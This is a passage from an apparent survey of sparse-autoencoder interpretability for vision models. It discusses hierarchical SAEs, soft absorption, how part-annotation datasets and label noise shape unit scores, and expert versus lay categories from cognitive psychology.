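| TopK | 11.0% | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 13.6% | 974 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Nested dictionaries | 10.7% | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Nested sparsity | 11.2% | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
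| H-SAE | 11.5% | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 6.1% | 0 | none | 0 |

Nearly all units were on the first two levels, except with nested sparsity. MP-SAE had no hierarchy, probably because subtracting each unit's contribution makes similar units unlikely to fire together. The other two models had a similar pattern, though the TopK SAE on DINOv2 also had about 100 units at level 3 or deeper.

The extra depth of the nested-sparsity design is less useful than it looks. Units on the second level were clearly more specific than those on the first, but specificity hardly changed below that. Around 1,700 of the design's units also fired together with a sibling in more than half of the cases where either fired. Some of the lower levels may therefore consist of near-duplicates rather than finer categories.

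In an ordinary TopK SAE, children were usually more specific than their parents and similar to one another, although its training does not encourage a hierarchy. However, a parent was often active without any of its children, and parent and child activation strengths were poorly matched. Nested dictionaries improved this firing behaviour, but their abstractness score was close to chance. So although they have the best evidence of reducing absorption in language models, they did not produce clear levels of abstraction on these images.

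H-SAE's abstractness score was close to zero, while ImageNet's class hierarchy scored 0.94. In almost every H-SAE link, the child's images were less alike than the parent's, when they should have been more alike. One parent fired on kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either, and the images for one of them had nothing obvious in common. Requiring a child to fire only with its parent evidently doesn't make the child a more specific version of the parent's concept.

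This shows that the structure can be perfectly regular while the units in it are meaningless. It doesn't refute the results of Muchane and colleagues on text, because Grandien and colleagues used image activations and only 361 general units, whereas the H-SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had thousands.

### Soft absorption

In ordinary absorption, the parent unit doesn't fire when the child unit does. Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form, which they call soft absorption, where both units fire but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger.

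A small change to the robin example shows how it can arise. Let the activation be *bird* plus $s$ times *robin*, where $s$ is how strongly the picture suggests a robin. Suppose the robin unit's direction has tilted slightly and now contains 0.3 of *bird* for every 1 of *robin*. When it supplies $s$ of *robin*, it also supplies $0.3s$ of *bird*, so the bird unit has to supply only

$$1 - 0.3s$$

The bird unit's activation falls from 0.7 at $s = 1$ to 0.4 at $s = 2$, so the evidence for a bird appears weaker when the robin is clearer. A test that checks only whether the bird unit fires would miss this problem.

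Every type of SAE with a hierarchy had a substantial number of families with this negative relationship, though the average correlation was positive. Matryoshka training reduces ordinary absorption, but neither it nor H-SAE's gating prevents the soft form. Grandien and colleagues suggest that the remedy may be to relax sparsity, since an SAE with consistent links could be more useful than a sparser one without them. That seems right for anyone who wants to use the hierarchy, but relaxing sparsity gives up some of the brevity that made SAEs readable.

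### Kinds, parts and swimming pools

In the nested-sparsity SAE for CLIP, one large family of units covers birds. It includes a chicken unit, with units for roosters, hens and eggs beneath it. The family also includes angels, probably because they have wings and feathers. Another family has a general unit for *pool*, with swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards beneath it. CLIP learned from captions, and these things share the word "pool" even though they don't look alike.

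These links record several different relations. A rooster is a kind of chicken, but an egg is something a chicken lays. An angel resembles a bird, and billiards shares the name "pool" with a swimming pool. H-SAE also put "Stanford" under "Bay Area", a link based on location.

Some definitions of a link deliberately include both types and parts or aspects. Grandien and colleagues define a link as one from a general property to a more specific one within its scope, which covers both "tennis is a sport" and a tennis racket as an aspect of tennis. Wittenmayer and colleagues say that a child of *turtle* may be a type, such as a leatherback turtle, or a part, such as a turtle's shell. Units for leatherbacks and shells both pass the test for a link to a turtle unit, because the turtle unit can be active wherever either of them is. They can also both pass the abstractness test, since pictures of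 turtle shells are probably more alike than pictures of turtles in general.

The hierarchy doesn't mark which links mean "is a" and which mean "has a", and the difference matters when someone draws a conclusion from them. A leatherback is a turtle, so it has a head and lays eggs, but a turtle's shell doesn't have a head or lay eggs.

Working with patches instead of whole images removes some bad links. In whole images, a cow unit may fire mostly when a field unit does, so *field* could pass as the parent of *cow*. Wittenmayer and colleagues avoid this by counting only cases where both units fire on the same patch. They also had people check about 1,000 units, with five raters per unit, and report that the links were accurate. But the raters judged how closely the two concepts were related, from "not at all" to "fully", which doesn't separate kinds from parts, since a turtle's shell is as closely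 related to a turtle as a leatherback is. Getting separate hierarchies of kinds and parts would require someone to label the links, or a test that can distinguish them, such as whether the child covers all of the parent's region or only part of it.

### Choosing where to read the tree

A linked hierarchy postpones the choice of level until after training. Even with perfect links, a person looking at the robin photograph would still have to decide whether to read *animal*, *bird* or *robin*, and the arguments for everyday and expert categories would apply to that decision much as before. But a birdwatcher and a child could use the same SAE at different levels, and someone who chose badly could switch levels without training another SAE.

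That is a real advantage, and reconstruction usually gets only slightly worse. The advantage depends on the general units being reliable, because a reader who stops at *bird* needs that unit to fire on every bird. Matryoshka training makes this much more likely, at least for first letters. The advantage also depends on having enough levels. *Animal*, *bird* and *robin* would take three, but in the designs that Grandien and colleagues tested on images, the only clear step in specificity was between the first level and the second.

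## How annotated image datasets fix the level being measured

Whether a unit seems to match a part, an object or an attribute depends on which labels people have added to the photographs. Someone decided whether to label a bird's head as a whole or its crown, beak and eyes separately, usually for a purpose other than interpreting a model.

### Network Dissection

The practice of scoring units against such labels goes back to Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, who studied single neurons in image classifiers. They wanted labels at many levels, so they merged several existing datasets into one called Broden. It has labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. (They tested neurons against 1,197 labels, fewer than these add up to, presumably because some words appear under more than one type.) They named each neuron as follows:

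1. They ran the Broden images through the network and recorded the neuron's activation at every position.
2. They found the level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and counted it as firing there.
3. They computed the IoU between the area where the neuron fires and the area of each label, added up over the dataset.
4. They gave the neuron the label with the highest IoU, as long as this was above 0.04.

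The IoU threshold of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of only 0.08, so a neuron can be named after a concept it matches poorly. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of named neurons but not the ranking of the networks.

The rule also favours labels that cover a small area. If a neuron fires on 0.5% of positions and a label fills 10% of them, the IoU can't exceed $0.5/10 = 0.05$, even if the neuron never fires outside the label. Every pixel in Broden has one of the 11 colour names, so the average colour fills about 9% of the images, and a neuron that fired only on that colour would have an IoU of about 0.055. No neuron could pass for a colour that fills more than 12.5% of the images.

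The wording of the labels matters too. Bau and colleagues merged them so that each corresponds to an English word, and ignored positions such as "left". A pixel on the left front leg of a black cat therefore has the labels *cat*, *leg* and *black*, and a neuron that fires on exactly the legs of cats can't be named "cat's leg". Suppose legs make up 20% of the area of cats, and cats' legs make up 5% of the area of all legs. The neuron's IoU is then 0.20 with *cat* and 0.05 with *leg*, so it is named "cat". If the dataset had fewer legs from tables and horses, the same neuron could have been named "leg".

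Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the names from Broden fit the neurons. For neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of these names in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82%, respectively, of names written by other people. Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure for the first layer to Broden, whose colours and textures suited only a minority of the neurons there. So part of the apparent difference in interpretability between early and late layers came from the list of labels. They also say that a neuron for a concept missing from Broden will score badly even if people understand it.

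### An animal's leg in six datasets

Parts are harder to list than objects, and the people who built the main part datasets chose them in very different ways.

Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014) created PASCAL-Part for *Detect What You Can*, to detect animals that are bent, partly hidden or far away. Their detector used only heads, torsos and legs, although the outlines they collected were more detailed. For ADE20K, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, let a single expert annotator choose the labels. The annotator outlined everything in each scene and added new names along the way. Some of the labels are for parts of parts, such as the rim of a car's wheel.

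*PartImageNet* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021) has one list of parts for each of 11 broad groups, so every four-legged animal has the same four parts. For simplicity, it counts horns as part of the head, since only some mammals have them. For *PACO*, Ramanathan, Kalia and colleagues (2023) searched the web for diagrams with queries such as "parts of a car" and kept the parts that are visible on most examples and easy to tell apart. They made up their own lists for objects without good diagrams, such as trash cans.

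*SPIN* (Myers-Dean, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) divides PartImageNet's parts into smaller ones. The team asked GPT-4 for subparts that a layperson would recognise, and three team members edited the answers. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels the parts in 100 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, reusing PartImageNet's labels for 90 classes. The team took most of the other part lists from Wikidata. Where Wikidata had no clear list, they asked volunteers which parts mattered to them, and the volunteers thought, for example, that a ram should have horns.

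| Dataset | Images with parts | Part classes | An animal's front leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part | 19,000 | 193 | leg, with its position (left front) |
| ADE20K | 12,600 | 476 | leg |
| PartImageNet | 24,000 | 40 | foot, which includes the leg |
| PACO | 76,700 | 456 | leg and foot |
| SPIN | 10,387 | 203 | up to nine pieces, from claws to upper arm |
| PartImageNet++ | 100,000 | 3,308 | foot |

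A unit that fires on dogs' paws would match *foot* in PACO, but it would miss most of the area labeled *foot* in PartImageNet. Labels for cars vary even more. PartImageNet gives a car three parts (body, tire and side mirror), PACO gives it 25, and SPIN divides the body alone into 23. PartImageNet uses "tire" for the whole wheel, while SPIN uses it for only one piece of the wheel and labels the rim and the hub cap separately.

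The number of part classes in a single dataset depends on how its labels are grouped. PartImageNet has 40 part classes if a bird's head and a fish's head count as different, 13 if all heads share one class, and 609 if each of its 158 kinds of object has its own parts. PASCAL-Part has 193 classes in full. *OV-PARTS* (2023) reduced these to 116 by merging the finest ones and dropping some objects, partly because very fine parts made it harder for models to generalise. *Matcher* (2023) used a version with 56, and Zhou and colleagues counted 40 after merging left and right. These decisions were sensible for training segmentation models, but they also determine how specific a unit can appear to be.

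The lists leave out some things that people can see. Ramanathan and colleagues had planned to label shape as an attribute in PACO, but annotators couldn't name more than half of the shape differences they noticed, so the final list has only colours, patterns, materials and degrees of transparency. For SPIN, GPT-4 suggested dividing birds' wings into groups of feathers that birdwatchers use, such as primaries and coverts, but Myers-Dean and colleagues left the wings undivided because the boundaries weren't clear enough. A unit for coverts would therefore have no label to match in SPIN.

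### Where the outlines fall

Annotators of two datasets that both use the label *head* may disagree about where the head ends. He et al. say that no set of rules can settle the boundary between head and body in every pose. SPIN lists the neck of a four-legged animal under both the head and the torso, which suggests that PartImageNet's annotators sometimes included the neck in the head and sometimes in the torso.

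Zhou and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement by asking the ADE20K annotator to label 61 images again six months later. Only 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. The rest had different outlines (5.7% of all pixels), had different names (6.0%) or belonged to objects that the annotator labelled in only one of the two rounds (5.9%). Some of the names differed in level, such as "palm tree" and "tree". When two experienced outsiders labelled 20 images, they disagreed with the ADE20K annotator on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels. Most of the disagreement for the one who disagreed less came from leaving objects out.

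Imprecise outlines affect scores most for small parts. In SPIN, 54% of the labelled subparts cover less than 32 by 32 pixels, about the area of five 14-pixel patches, and they get smaller if a researcher shrinks the photograph to fit the model. If a unit misses one of those five patches and fires on a neighbouring one instead, its F1 is 0.80. The same mistake on a 100-patch bird would give an F1 of 0.99.

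### The same unit under two schemes

Take a unit that fires on exactly the 100 patches of a bird's head. Against the label *head*, its F1 is 1.0. Now suppose the annotators divided the head into a crown of 70 patches, a beak of 20 and an eye of 10, and had no label for the whole. The unit covers all of the crown and 30 other patches, so its F1 against *crown* is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 70}{2 \times 70 + 30} \approx 0.82$$

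The same unit that was a perfect head detector now measures as a fairly good crown detector, with an F1 of 0.82 against *crown*, 0.33 against *beak* and 0.18 against *eye*. When one area lies inside the other, F1 depends only on how much of the larger area the smaller one fills, so it doesn't show whether the unit is too broad or too narrow for the label. An F1 of 0.82 would also pass the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 used in the protein studies, so a researcher could easily report a "crown unit".

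The choice of labels can also reverse a comparison between SAEs. Suppose one SAE has a single head unit and another has separate units for the crown, the beak and the eye. Each label is matched with the best unit available:

| Labels | SAE with one head unit | SAE with three smaller units |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Crown, beak and eye (average) | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Someone with the first set of labels would prefer the first SAE, and someone with the second set would prefer the other. Both would be right about their own labels, but neither could tell from their result which SAE is more interpretable. The same caution applies to DisParQ's low consistency on PartImageNet, where a concept that always marked horns could only count as a poor match for *head*.

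Nested labels let a researcher test a unit at several levels. With SPIN, a researcher can score one unit against *bird*, *head* and *beak* and report all three results. PartImageNet++ also records 317 cases in which one labelled part includes another, such as a head and its horns. Researchers can only test levels that someone has labelled, though, and most datasets have one or two.

### Matching groups of units

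Klotz and colleagues address one side of the problem by letting several units match a single label, which helps when feature splitting has divided a concept. They used two datasets with very different labels. CUB labels photographs of 200 bird species with 312 attributes, such as "breast pattern: striped", while COCO labels 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs with 128 to 4,096 units on each dataset, using whole-image activations from CLIP and DINOv2.

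For each label, their method builds a group of up to three units:

1. It finds the unit whose firing best matches the images with the label.
2. It sets aside the labelled images on which that unit fires.
3. It finds the unit that best matches the labelled images that remain.
4. It counts the group as firing whenever any of its units fires, and stops if a new unit doesn't improve the group's F1.

To choose units, the recommended version uses $F_{0.5}$, which gives precision more weight than recall:

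$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{0.25 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 100 images have a label. Unit A fires on 45 of them, unit B fires on the other 55, and neither fires on any other image. Unit C fires on all 100 but also on 150 images without the label. A method that favoured recall might start with C, leaving no labelled images to explain. With $F_{0.5}$, B scores 0.86, A scores 0.80 and C scores 0.45. The method picks B and then A, which together match the label perfectly.

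Groups did better than single units for all four types of SAE on both datasets. Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of a random SAE that can also form groups, so allowing groups doesn't automatically raise the result. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 units, their method of choosing units one after another scored 0.40 on COCO after the subtraction, compared with 0.16 when they took the ten best individual matches for each label. In one test that allowed up to 20 units per group, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer.

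The method can't repair every mismatch. It combines units with "or", so it can rejoin a concept divided among several units, but it can't narrow a broad one. An image of a striped belly, for example, should activate both a unit for stripes and a unit for bellies, but a group of the two fires if either one does, so it also fires for plain bellies. The method also doesn't combine labels. In the example of the bird's head, three small units could together match *head*, but the head unit couldn't match *crown*, *beak* and *eye* together.

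### Objects and bird attributes

SAEs had higher matching scores for COCO's objects than for CUB's attributes, but the scores alone don't show that SAEs are better suited to everyday objects. To check their edited images, Klotz and colleagues trained an ordinary supervised image classifier on each set of labels, and the average F1 was also higher for the objects (0.62) than for the attributes (0.42). So at least some of the difference comes from the labels and photographs rather than from the way an SAE divides a model's activations.

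They also trained a linear probe for each bird attribute, which is a simple classifier that can use all the model's activations at once. The probes recovered the attributes better than the small groups of matched units did, at every width and for every type of SAE. This could mean that the SAEs lost some of the information or spread it over more units than the groups allowed.

Human labels favour some levels over others, but they have a clear advantage over measures that avoid them, because they can show that an SAE has learned something. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations, and their label-based matching scores were clearly lower for both of the latter. A popular label-free score, based on how similar a unit's images are to one another, hardly changed when they averaged it over all the units. This is a somewhat unfair use of the score,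 which was designed for judging single units.

### Changing one thing in a photograph

A unit can match a label without detecting what the label describes. In a TopK SAE with 2,048 units, the unit that best matched "sports ball" activated most strongly on four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball, so the unit may have been responding to tennis.

To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of photographs that are meant to differ in one respect. Their synCUB dataset has 2,933 pairs in which a bird keeps its pose and background but changes one attribute, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one. Their synCOCO dataset has 2,534 pairs, each showing a scene with and without one kind of object. For synCOCO, the team only removed objects, because adding, for example, a car to a kitchen would produce an unrealistic picture.

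The test checks whether the matched group switches on or off as it should. Let $g$ be 1 if any unit in the group fires on an image and 0 otherwise. The score is

$$\text{average}\big(g_{\text{after}} - g_{\text{before}}\big)_{\text{added}} - \text{average}\big(g_{\text{after}} - g_{\text{before}}\big)_{\text{removed}}$$

where the first average is for the attribute that the edit adds and the second is for the one it removes. A perfect group scores $1 - (-1) = 2$ on synCUB. On synCOCO nothing is added, so the maximum is 1 and the scores for the two datasets aren't directly comparable.

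Wider dictionaries often matched the labels better without responding better to the edits. With groups of units and activations from CLIP, the results were:

| SAE type | Width with the best match on CUB | Response to bird edits as width grows | Response to object removal as width grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,048 | peaks early, then falls sharply | falls at large widths |
| BatchTopK | 512 | rises and falls with the match | falls at large widths |
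| Matryoshka | 256 | rises and falls with the match | best at 2,048, then level |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | roughly level | falls only at 4,096 |

Across all the SAEs, a better match on CUB usually went with a better response to the edits. On COCO, this relationship was almost absent for groups and negative for single units. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate widths, which is reasonable for their data, but the pattern was weaker with DINOv2, where the Matryoshka SAE responded best to bird edits at the largest widths. Overfitting may also explain some of the decline on CUB, since the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed new bird photographs less accurately as they got wider. Even 4,096 units is few compared with the 32,000 in the DINOv2 dictionary described at the start.

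The test also counts a response only when a unit switches on or off, so it misses changes in strength, such as a drop from a strong activation to a barely positive one. The edits aren't perfect either. When Klotz and colleagues rechecked a sample of bird pairs that had passed their automatic filter, they rejected about 11%. The groups for attributes that an edit was supposed to leave alone also switched on or off 21% of the time on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO. They describe these rates as low, but 21% seems high for a test of whether units respond selectively.

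### Noise in the bird labels

Klotz and colleagues found several reasons for poor matches when they looked at the bird photographs. For "breast pattern: striped", the matched units picked out birds that did have stripes, but one showed them only partly and another was clearly mislabelled. For "upperparts color: orange", three of the four strongest images lacked the label because the orange was on the birds' undersides. Here the labels were probably right and the units were less specific, detecting orange wherever it appeared. For "underparts color: purple", none of the four images had the attribute, most likely because few birds in CUB do.

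All three cases lower the score, but only the last two reflect something about the SAE. The effect of wrong labels also depends on how common the attribute is. Suppose annotators miss 10% of the birds that have an attribute and wrongly mark 5% of those that don't, and a unit fires on exactly the right birds. These error rates are invented but not extreme. Ramanathan and colleagues repeatedly corrected PACO's attribute labels to bring them in line with experts' and reached a little over 85% agreement.

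| Photographs with the attribute, out of 1,000 | Correctly marked | Missed | Wrongly marked | F1 of a perfect unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 360 | 40 | 30 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 49 | 0.41 |

The middle row is close to the average in CUB, where a photograph has about 32 of the 312 attributes. The score falls by more than half from the most common attribute to the rarest, even with the same annotators and an equally good unit. Specific labels usually apply to fewer images than general ones, so labeling noise makes units for specific concepts look worse even when they are just as accurate.

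Label noise can't explain all of the gap between units and probes on CUB, because Klotz and colleagues scored both against the same labels. But the probes also learned from those labels. If annotators tended to miss faint stripes, a probe could learn to miss them too and score higher, while an SAE trained without labels wouldn't learn that error from them.

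## Where expert and lay categories disagree

In CUB, ornithologists defined the 200 species, while paid online workers marked the colours and patterns in each photograph. Researchers who compare units with "human concepts" therefore have to say whose concepts they mean. For the basic level, the concepts studied are mostly those of university students, and Medin and Atran, in *The Native Mind*, object to psychology's focus on such "standard populations". Sometimes a language model chooses the concepts. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked up SAE units using two lists of concepts, one curated by people and the other by a language model.

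### Birdwatchers and dog breeders

An airplane mechanic in Rosch's original study gave answers about airplanes that were quite unlike everyone else's. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) followed this up in *Object Categories and Expertise* by studying 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years' experience. Each group also served as novices in the other's field, so differences in intelligence or motivation can't easily explain the results.

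In the first task, people had two minutes to list the features of each of 20 things, including animals, birds, dogs, four kinds of bird and four breeds of dog. A feature counted as new only if the person hadn't already listed it for a broader category. Adding up the averages for behaviours, parts, and colours or sizes gives these totals:

| | New features of *bird* or *dog* | New features of a species or breed |
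|---|---|---|
| Bird experts on birds | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Dog experts on birds | 8.2 | 5.9 |
| Dog experts on dogs | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Bird experts on dogs | 8.8 | 5.6 |

Experts' basic level stayed about the same as novices', but experts listed more features for the categories below it. For birds, many of the added features were behaviours, such as habitat and feeding (5.1 per species for experts, 3.2 for novices). Bird experts named about as many parts of each species as novices, but they described more of them, as in "elongated beak" instead of "beak". So a bird expert's idea of a robin relies heavily on attributes of parts, and on habits that a still photograph may not show. A vision model's robin unit could pick out exactly the right birds and still leave out much of what an expert means by "robin".

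The second task was naming. Tanaka and Taylor showed experts 86 pictures, including four birds and four dogs, at a rate of about one every two seconds. The experts used the specific name for 57% of the pictures in their own field and 21% of those in the other. They could name nearly all of these pictures specifically when asked, so the 21% wasn't due to ignorance. The two groups also differed from each other. Bird experts used a name like "robin" for 74% of the birds, but dog experts named the breed for only 40% of the dogs. Tanaka and Taylor's explanation is that birdwatching largely consists of identifying species, whereas dog experts tend to handle, train and breed one or two breeds.

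In the third task, people read a name, saw a picture and decided whether the two matched. These are the average times in milliseconds for correct matches, across both groups:

| | *Animal* | *Bird* or *dog* | Species or breed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own field | 729 | 623 | 622 |
| Other field | 746 | 688 | 778 |

The tie between 623 and 622 depends partly on the design. Three judges chose the wrong species names so that the two birds would look as different as possible, and participants saw a list of all 16 species and breeds beforehand. Experts would presumably take longer to reject one sparrow in favour of another. But the novices had the same advantages and were still much slower at the specific level, so the effect of expertise is convincing. Many of the same people took part in all three tasks, so the tasks are not independent replications.

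Tanaka and Taylor argued that *dog* is still the broadest category whose members look alike, even for experts, and that expertise only makes the level below easier to use, so they did not conclude that the basic level had moved. In a later review, *The Expertise of Perception*, Tanaka and Philibert (2022) distinguish a "structural" basic level, which depends on how things look, from a "psychological" one, which depends on the observer's experience. Category utility also gives reason for caution about claiming a shift, since a more specific level scores higher than the basic level only when each kind has many features of its own.

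Kathy Johnson and Carolyn Mervis reached a similar conclusion in 1997 by comparing songbird experts with different amounts of knowledge. As knowledge increased, more specific categories began to work like basic ones, but the original basic level kept its privileged status. For interpretability, this favours having units for both *bird* and *robin* over replacing *bird* with *robin*.

Practice in naming seems to matter more than exposure. Tanaka and Philibert describe a 2005 training study in which novices saw ten kinds of owl and ten kinds of wading bird equally often, but learned species names for only one of the two families. They became better at telling apart the birds they had learned to name by species.

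Knowledge can also change how people group things. Tanaka and Philibert report that a boy with an intense interest in birds could identify 118 kinds of perching bird before he was five. When asked which two of three birds went together, he chose by diet or habitat, while other children his age chose by appearance.

### Tree experts and fishers

Experts in the same field should agree if expertise only adds detail. Douglas Medin, Elizabeth Lynch, John Coley and Scott Atran tested this in 1997 with three kinds of tree expert from the Chicago area: taxonomists, landscapers and park maintenance workers. They asked each person to sort the names of local trees into groups, then to combine those groups into larger ones and divide them into smaller ones, which produced a complete hierarchy for each person.

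To compare two hierarchies, researchers measure the distance between every pair of species in each one by counting how many levels up they must go before the two species are in the same group. They then correlate one person's distances with another's, or with those in the scientific classification. They conclude that a group of people shares a hierarchy if a single underlying pattern accounts for most of the agreement between its members.

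Suppose a botanist groups four trees by genus, putting sugar maple with boxelder and American elm with Siberian elm. A landscaper puts sugar maple with American elm, because both are handsome street trees, and boxelder with Siberian elm, because both spread like weeds. Both sort the trees into two groups of two, so neither grouping is more specific. Yet they agree on whether two trees belong together for only two of the six pairs, and the correlation between their pairwise distances is -0.5.

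The real experts differed similarly. Taxonomists and maintenance workers both grouped trees largely by physical features, but weighted those features differently. Landscapers grouped trees by their uses in planting. When the researchers asked the experts to make inferences about the trees, the taxonomists' and maintenance workers' answers followed their own groups, but the landscapers' answers did not. A person can evidently group the same trees in more than one way, and a sorting task may reveal only one of them.

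Experts and novices can also agree on what belongs to a category but disagree about its best examples. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate how good an example of a tree each of 48 species was. Novices gave the highest ratings to the most familiar trees, while experts gave them to tall trees that don't grow like weeds. Neither group favored the most average trees, the ones most similar to all the others. This is a problem for anyone who labels a unit from the images that activate it most strongly, because those images may not be the ones either group would choose to illustrate the category.

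Experts' categories are sometimes further from scientific ones than novices' are. In 1989, James Boster and Jeffrey Johnson compared how sport fishers and people with little experience of fishing judged the similarity of fish. The novices relied on form, such as body shape and fins, which anyone can see. The fishers also considered what the fish are good for, such as eating or sport, which takes experience to learn, so their judgements were further from the scientific classification. A vision model trained only on photographs is in a similar position to the novices, so its units might well match a taxonomist's categories better than a fisher's.

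Despite these differences, experts and lay people may classify things by the same basic principles, as *Explaining Expert Categorisation* argues. Any two things are similar in some ways and not in others, and on this view, people's explanations of the world determine which similarities count. This fits the landscapers well. Lay people also group things by use, as in "houseplants" or "pets", but experts know more about the uses.

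### Itza' Maya and American students

Rosch's students treated *tree* and *fish* as basic, one level above *oak* and *trout*, which Berlin's evidence had suggested were basic. Tanaka and Philibert describe the same split in a 1978 comparison of children. Children in an American city called most plants by broad names such as "tree", while Tzeltal Maya children in Mexico used names at about the level of *oak*.

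Rosch's explanation is that city students know little about nature. Medin and Waxman consider two others in *Conceptual organization*. One is that a rainforest has more species than an American city, so "bird" and "fish" are less informative there. The other is that Berlin's measures relied mostly on names, while Rosch's made more use of perceptual tasks.

Coley, Medin and Atran tried to settle the matter in 1997 by giving people from both kinds of society the same task. *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) describes the task. Students at Northwestern University read, for example, that all trout have a certain enzyme, and rated from 1 to 9 how likely it was that all fish have it. The Itza' Maya, who live in the rainforest of Guatemala and know it well, answered similar questions about diseases, such as whether a disease of green agoutis (large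 rodents) would also affect all other agoutis. The researchers looked for the broadest level to which people would generalise with confidence.

The researchers expected the Itza' to make inferences at the level of *oak* and *trout*, and the students at the level of *tree* and *fish*. Instead, both groups used the level of *oak* and *trout*. They were about as confident in generalising to all oaks as to a single type of oak, and much less confident in generalising to all trees. So American students apparently make inferences at a more specific level than they use for naming, although the naming results came from different students, at Berkeley, two decades earlier.

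Coley and colleagues suggest that the students were relying on expectation, not knowledge. Someone who knows almost nothing about oaks can tell from the name that a red oak is a kind of oak, and may assume that members of any category with a short name of its own share hidden properties. The Itza' could base the same answers on experience. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. *Expertise Effects on the Biological Basic Level* (Proffitt, 1997) compared tree experts, birdwatchers and students, and no level of the biological categories met the criteria for a basic level. The most cautious reading is that the basic level for living things depends on what people need to do with the categories.

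In another 1997 study, Alejandro López and colleagues had Itza' Maya and students from Michigan sort the mammals of their own regions. Members of each group largely agreed with one another, and the two groups' hierarchies differed from the scientific one in similar ways. But the Itza' made finer divisions and gave more weight to ecology.

The students and the Itza' differed most clearly in how they reasoned. The researchers described one new disease that affected two similar mammals and another that affected two very different ones, and asked which was more likely to affect all mammals. The students tended to choose the second disease because it had already appeared in distant parts of the hierarchy. The Itza' did not, and they gave ecological reasons for their answers, such as how the animals might pass on a disease.

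This difference may be mostly one of knowledge rather than culture. In *Expertise and category-based induction*, Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000) asked American landscapers, taxonomists and park workers similar questions about trees. Like the Itza', these experts did not consistently choose the more varied pair, and they often reasoned about how a disease would spread. They therefore resembled the Itza' more than they resembled American students, whose concepts are usually taken to represent everyone's.

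Categories vary only within limits. Atran, Medin and Ross, in *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge*, say that all societies seem to classify animals and plants in similar ways. A unit for oaks or woodpeckers would make sense to many people, even if they disagreed about which other kinds to group with them.

### Three kinds of disagreement

When two people's categories differ, the difference can be of three kinds, and each needs a different remedy. To find out which one applies, ask both people to go through the same pictures and mark the members of their category, then compare the two sets:

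| Disagreement | Example | The two sets of pictures | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer divisions of one hierarchy | *bird* and *robin* | one lies inside the other | add a level |
| Different hierarchies | *maple* and *weed tree* | they partly overlap | keep both hierarchies |
| Different words for one category | *puma* and *cougar* | they are the same | record the synonym |

The same check works with the scores for units. Either precision or recall is 1 if one set lies inside the other, and both are below 1 if the sets partly overlap. F1 alone can't distinguish these cases because it can have the same value in both. A few careless labels also produce a partial overlap, so someone has to look at the pictures that the two people labeled differently.

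Adding levels to a hierarchy helps only when one category lies inside the other. A boxelder is both a *maple* and a *weed tree*, but a sugar maple isn't a weed tree and a Siberian elm isn't a maple, so neither category can go above the other. As with the red-triangle unit, a boxelder unit in H-SAE or Tree SAE could have only one of these categories as its parent. A graph in which a unit can have several parents would hold both links, but someone would have to record which hierarchy each link belongs to.

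A difference in hierarchy is also the easiest kind of disagreement to mistake for a bad unit. Suppose a unit fires on boxelders and Siberian elms and on no other trees. A lay rater would probably find nothing in common among the images and call the unit meaningless, and the unit would probably get a low score on a measure based on botanical families. A landscaper might name it at once. Raters' failure to name a unit is therefore weaker evidence that it is meaningless when they all have similar backgrounds, though there may be puzzling units that no expert could name.

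Differences in wording matter less, but they can go unnoticed. Americans use "robin" for *Turdus migratorius*, while British people use it for a smaller bird of another family. The same unit could therefore score very differently on two datasets that both use the label "robin".

### Abstraction Alignment

Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Abstraction Alignment*, propose a way to compare a model with a hierarchy that people have written down. They study the model's outputs, not its units, and assume that a model confuses things it treats as similar. For each image:

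1. The model gives a probability to every class, such as *oak* or *shark*.
2. The method adds up the probabilities within each broader category, so the probability of *tree* is the sum for all the kinds of tree.
3. It measures the model's uncertainty at both levels and takes the difference.

Averaged over a set of images $D$, the score, which they call abstraction match, is

$$M = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\big(H_i^{\text{classes}} - H_i^{\text{groups}}\big), \qquad H = -\sum_v v \log_2 v$$

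where $v$ runs over the probabilities at one level. The uncertainty $H$, known as entropy, is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one answer.

For three images from the study, the model's probability is split roughly 60/20/20 among three classes, an uncertainty of about 1.37 bits. In the first, all three classes are kinds of tree, so moving up a level removes all the uncertainty because all the probability goes to *tree*. In the second, the classes belong to three unrelated groups, and moving up removes none of it. In the third, the classes are shark, whale and dolphin. If *shark* has the 60%, the groups *fish* and *aquatic mammals* get 60% and 40%, and moving up removes only about 29% of the uncertainty.

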